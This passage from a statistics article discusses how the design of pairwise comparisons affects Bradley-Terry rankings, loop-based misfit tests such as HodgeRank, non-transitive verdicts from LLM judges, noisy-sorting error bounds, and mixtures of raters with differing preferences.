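| 40% each | 20% | 1.84, 1.36, 1 | 0.65 |
| 45% each | 10% | 4, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| 49% each | 2% | 11.3, 3.4, 1 | 0.92 |
| 50% each | 0 | 16, 4, 1 | 0.94 |

The best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair is sampled, because sampling sets each pair's weight in the average divergence. Equal scores give a divergence of 0.193 on every pair, so their average is always 0.193. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 give 0.044 on A–B and B–C but 0.832 on C–A. Their average is 0.306 under equal sampling, which is worse than equal scores, but falls to 0.122 under the 45–45–10 split, which is better.

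In the last row, the prediction is 16/17, and the scores fit the two compared pairs perfectly. A comes first only because nobody compared it with C. Leaving out A–B instead would put B first, and leaving out B–C would put C first, so the designer can make any of the three items come first by choosing which pair to leave out.

If every pair has some data, reweighting of the kind Arena uses can undo the effect of uneven sampling. In the 45–45–10 design, counting each C–A comparison 4.5 times as heavily as the others restores equal scores. But the analyst still has to choose the weights. With equal weights, the scores describe performance against a typical opponent. A company that knows how often its users will face each choice might prefer to weight the pairs in those proportions.

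### Only loops can show misfit

When the comparison graph is a spanning tree, a single set of scores can always match the observed odds exactly, provided those odds are finite. This is because the tree has n − 1 edges, one for each free score difference. Fang and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model uses these n − 1 numbers to describe all n(n − 1)/2 win probabilities. A tree supplies no data on the other pairs, so a laboratory that compares every model only with one baseline will never see evidence against its scores.

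Each edge beyond the first n − 1 closes one more independent loop. With ten items, the star and the path have no loops, the barbell has 12 and the round robin has 36. The barbell's 12 all lie inside one group or the other, so they don't test the comparison that joins the groups.

One can test a loop by adding up the log odds around it. Under the Bradley-Terry model the sum is zero, because the score differences cancel. In the cycle above, the sum is three times log 4, or 4.16. With 30 comparisons per pair, its standard error is about 0.79, so the misfit is obvious. In the first section's loop, where each of the three results was 20 wins out of 30, the sum is only 0.69, with a standard error of 0.67. A sum of that size would need about 112 comparisons per pair to reach two standard errors.

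Sparse graphs that are good for estimating scores can be poor for this test. If each of 100 items has four random partners, the graph has 101 independent loops but, on average, only four or five triangles. The other loops are longer, and each extra edge in a loop adds noise to the sum around it.

In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) combine all the loops in one calculation, now known as HodgeRank. It can fit scores to the observed log odds of all compared pairs by least squares, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. The fitted score differences are the score part of the data, and the residuals are the cyclic part. The weighted sums of squares of the two parts add up to that of the original log odds, so each part's share of the total can be calculated. In the example with three results of 20 out of 30, the score part accounts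 for eight ninths of the total and the cyclic part for one ninth. In the 0.8 cycle with equal sampling, the cyclic part accounts for all of it.

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the residual a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Chance alone produces some residual, so the size must be compared with what chance would produce. If the model holds, the sum of the squared residuals, each multiplied by the information collected on its pair, should be close to the number of independent loops. For the 0.8 cycle with 30 comparisons per pair, the sum is about 28, well above the value of about 1 expected for a single loop.

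HodgeRank then splits the cyclic part into inconsistency within triangles and inconsistency around longer loops. Jiang and colleagues suggest that when the triangle part is large, the order of close neighbours is unreliable but the broad order can still be trusted. For example, diners' combined preferences might form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even though nearly all the diners prefer the second group. Large inconsistency around longer loops is more serious. The paper includes a graph in which every triangle is consistent but a loop of six items is not.

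*HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) warns that with such loops, removing some comparisons can make any item the winner. A designer can rule these loops out by choosing a graph in which every loop breaks down into triangles. For example, comparing A with C splits the loop A–B–C–D into the triangles A–B–C and A–C–D, because the log odds for A and C cancel when the sums around the two triangles are added. The complete graph has this property.

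### How often are judgements cyclic?

Single verdicts can form cycles even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, so cycle counts need careful interpretation. If three items have strengths 4, 2 and 1 and a judge compares each pair once, the results form a cycle 18% of the time. If the three items are equally strong, each verdict is a coin toss and the figure is 25%.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the share of prompts on which a judge's preferences among three AI models' answers were inconsistent. For GPT-4-Turbo, the share was 4.0% when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21% to 23% in every case, hardly better than chance. Both judges are now old models. The researchers showed every pair of answers in both orders, which removes some of the cycles caused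 by a preference for one position.

Averaged over all prompts, the GPT-4-Turbo verdicts contained no cycle among the 20 models tested. But the sizes of the win rates were inconsistent enough that the ranking changed with the choice of baseline. Replacing the star design with a round robin and Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.950 to 0.964.

Later judges seem to produce fewer cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a cycle rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o on answers from the Nectar dataset, and a higher rate for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy can improve even as cycles become more common, as happened when judges reasoned step by step before ranking a pair.

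In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small language models decide which of two homeless households should get housing first, and which of two emergency patients was more urgent. The share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of cases grew. The researchers contrast this with a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, in which the share falls like 1/n² as the number of items, n, grows. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the smaller sets in the experiment were random samples of the full set, and random sampling leaves the expected share of cyclic triples unchanged under any model. The share falls in their Bradley-Terry model because new items are added at the ends of the scale, which makes most triples easy to order.

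Of the three judges, a Llama model had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but a Qwen model gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both cycles and similarity across runs.

Comparing each pair repeatedly makes it possible to separate misfit from noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare all 1,225 pairs among 50 items many times, on four tasks. They tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which holds in both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. This property means that if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least one half, then A beats C with a probability at least as high as the larger of those two.

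One of the tasks used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations exceeded what chance would produce for every model and task, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed. The median excess ranged from 0.0002 to 0.092 in win probability. The test only approximates each item's score by its average win rate, so the smallest excesses deserve little weight.

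Huang and colleagues found that comparison graphs with more cycles of three or four models tended to produce rankings further from Arena's. They wrote four paraphrases of each of 80 questions and had GPT-5 compare the answers of 20 models to every version, which gave 50 complete graphs in each of eight subject categories. They measured distance from Arena's ranking on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed). The average distance was 0.068 when they resampled from all the graphs in a category, and 0.056 when they sampled only from the 25 with the fewest cycles. With a smaller judge, Prometheus, the same filtering reduced the distance from 0.083 to 0.070. Filtering helped in five of the eight categories for each judge.

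With GPT-5, the filtering also cut the number of categories that showed clear signs of misfit from two to none. This second result is much weaker evidence, because discarding the most cyclic graphs automatically makes the rest look consistent. Huang and colleagues accept that if the preferences really are cyclic, the filtered ranking only approximates them.

### When a connected graph is not enough

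When a single set of scores does not fit, one option is to assume less. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) keeps strong stochastic transitivity but drops the scores. It also studies a special case, noisy sorting, in which the better item of any pair wins with the same probability however far apart the two are in the ranking. A connected comparison graph, which is enough for the Bradley-Terry model, is no longer enough.

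In a star graph, two items that both beat the centre can be ranked under the Bradley-Terry model by how often they beat it. Under noisy sorting, they beat it equally often, so even unlimited comparisons can't show which is better. More generally, under noisy sorting, if a group of items are next to each other in the true order and none are compared with each other, reversing their order doesn't change the probability of any outcome in the comparisons that are made.

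From this, Pananjady and colleagues derive a lower bound on the worst-case error. If the largest group without internal edges has a items, the average squared error in the win probabilities is at least

a(a − 1) / (4n²)

for any method and any amount of data. For a star with 100 items this is 0.243. Answering 0.5 for every pair never gives an error above 0.25, so the star is almost worthless. Ten reference items, each compared with the other 90, do little better, with a bound of 0.20, although under the Bradley-Terry model that design needs only 1.6 times as many comparisons as a round robin. The path has a bound of 0.061. So does the barbell, by a similar argument about swapping its two groups.

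These bounds allow the items to sit in the worst possible places in the graph. A designer can avoid this by assigning items to places at random. Pananjady and colleagues show that one can then simply rank items by their share of wins, because each item faces a random sample of opponents. With one comparison per edge, the average squared error for noisy sorting is at most a constant times the average over items of

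1/√d,

where d is the item's number of partners. Their guarantee for general strong stochastic transitivity has the same form, but uses two independent random assignments and a more elaborate method.

The bound depends on how many partners the items have, not on how well connected the graph is. The error therefore shrinks as the groups grow even when the graph consists of two complete groups with no edge between them. Random assignment makes this possible because the two groups are then about equally good on average. With arbitrary placements it would be impossible, even under the Bradley-Terry model. The star, the path and the cycle still fail because most of their items have only one or two partners. A designer who doubts the Bradley-Terry model has reason to shuffle the items before assigning pairs and to give every item more partners than the four or so that are enough for estimating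 scores.

### Raters with different preferences

Cycles can also come from pooling the judgments of raters who are each consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century.

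A rater with a consistent order can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three probabilities sum to at most 2 across any pool of such raters. In the 0.8 cycle they sum to 2.4, so differences between consistent raters cannot explain it, but a judge who applies different criteria to different pairs could produce it.

Pooling raters can produce preferences that no single set of scores fits, even when those preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 70% of raters have strengths of 100, 10 and 1 for A, B and C, and 30% have the reverse. Across all raters, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.664 each, and A beats C with probability 0.696. If the design compares only A with B and B with C, the fitted scores predict 0.796 for A over C. The scores still rank the items correctly, but their values depend on which pairs are compared.

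The usual model for such data is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, in which a share ω_h of the judgements follows the h-th set of scores:

P(i beats j) = sum over h of ω_h / (1 + exp(−(theta_i^h − theta_j^h))).

Fang and colleagues describe these mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze". Part of the difficulty is that there can be more unknowns than probabilities to estimate them from. Without records of which judgements came from the same rater, the data give only one probability per compared pair. A mixture of K sets of scores has K(n − 1) score differences and K − 1 free shares. For two sets and three items, that is five unknowns and at most three probabilities. Two sets need at least five items to have enough pairs. With 50 items, two sets have 99 unknowns and three have 149. Comparing each item with four others gives 100 probabilities, which is enough for two sets but not three.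 Even enough pairs do not guarantee a unique answer. Records of which rater gave each answer help because they show which preferences go together.

Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five sets of scores, plus a chance of random answers, to their language-model data and to human answers from the Moral Machine. The human data split into three sets, with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest favored children and pregnant women, and the second favored law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. For most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted answers for pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single set of scores.

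The individual components are less certain than the predictions. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four sets of scores well but did worse with five. Two of the language models had effective counts of almost 4.9, close to the method's maximum of five. Chawla and colleagues add that errors correlated across items could look like a mixture, and that nothing outside the comparisons has confirmed the components. Some look more like confusion than values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third by population in two components and 41st in the largest component.

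Even when a designer wants only one pooled set of scores, it matters which raters judge which pairs. Suppose items A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for half the raters, and 1, 2 and 4 for the other half. If both halves judge every pair equally often, each pair splits evenly and all three items get the same score. But if only the first half judges A against B, only the second half judges B against C, and both halves judge A against C equally often, then A and C each beat B two times in three and tie with each other. The fitted strengths are 2, 1 and 2, which puts B last, although every rater places B in the middle.

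Each half of the raters still supplies half of all the comparisons, so checking the overall mix of raters would not reveal the problem. A loop test would also miss it, because strengths of 2, 1 and 2 match all three results exactly. The problem can arise if raters choose their own questions or if specialists judge only the pairs in their field. Assigning raters to pairs at random prevents it. If the analyst knows each rater's group, and every group has judged every pair, weighting the groups equally within each pair corrects it.
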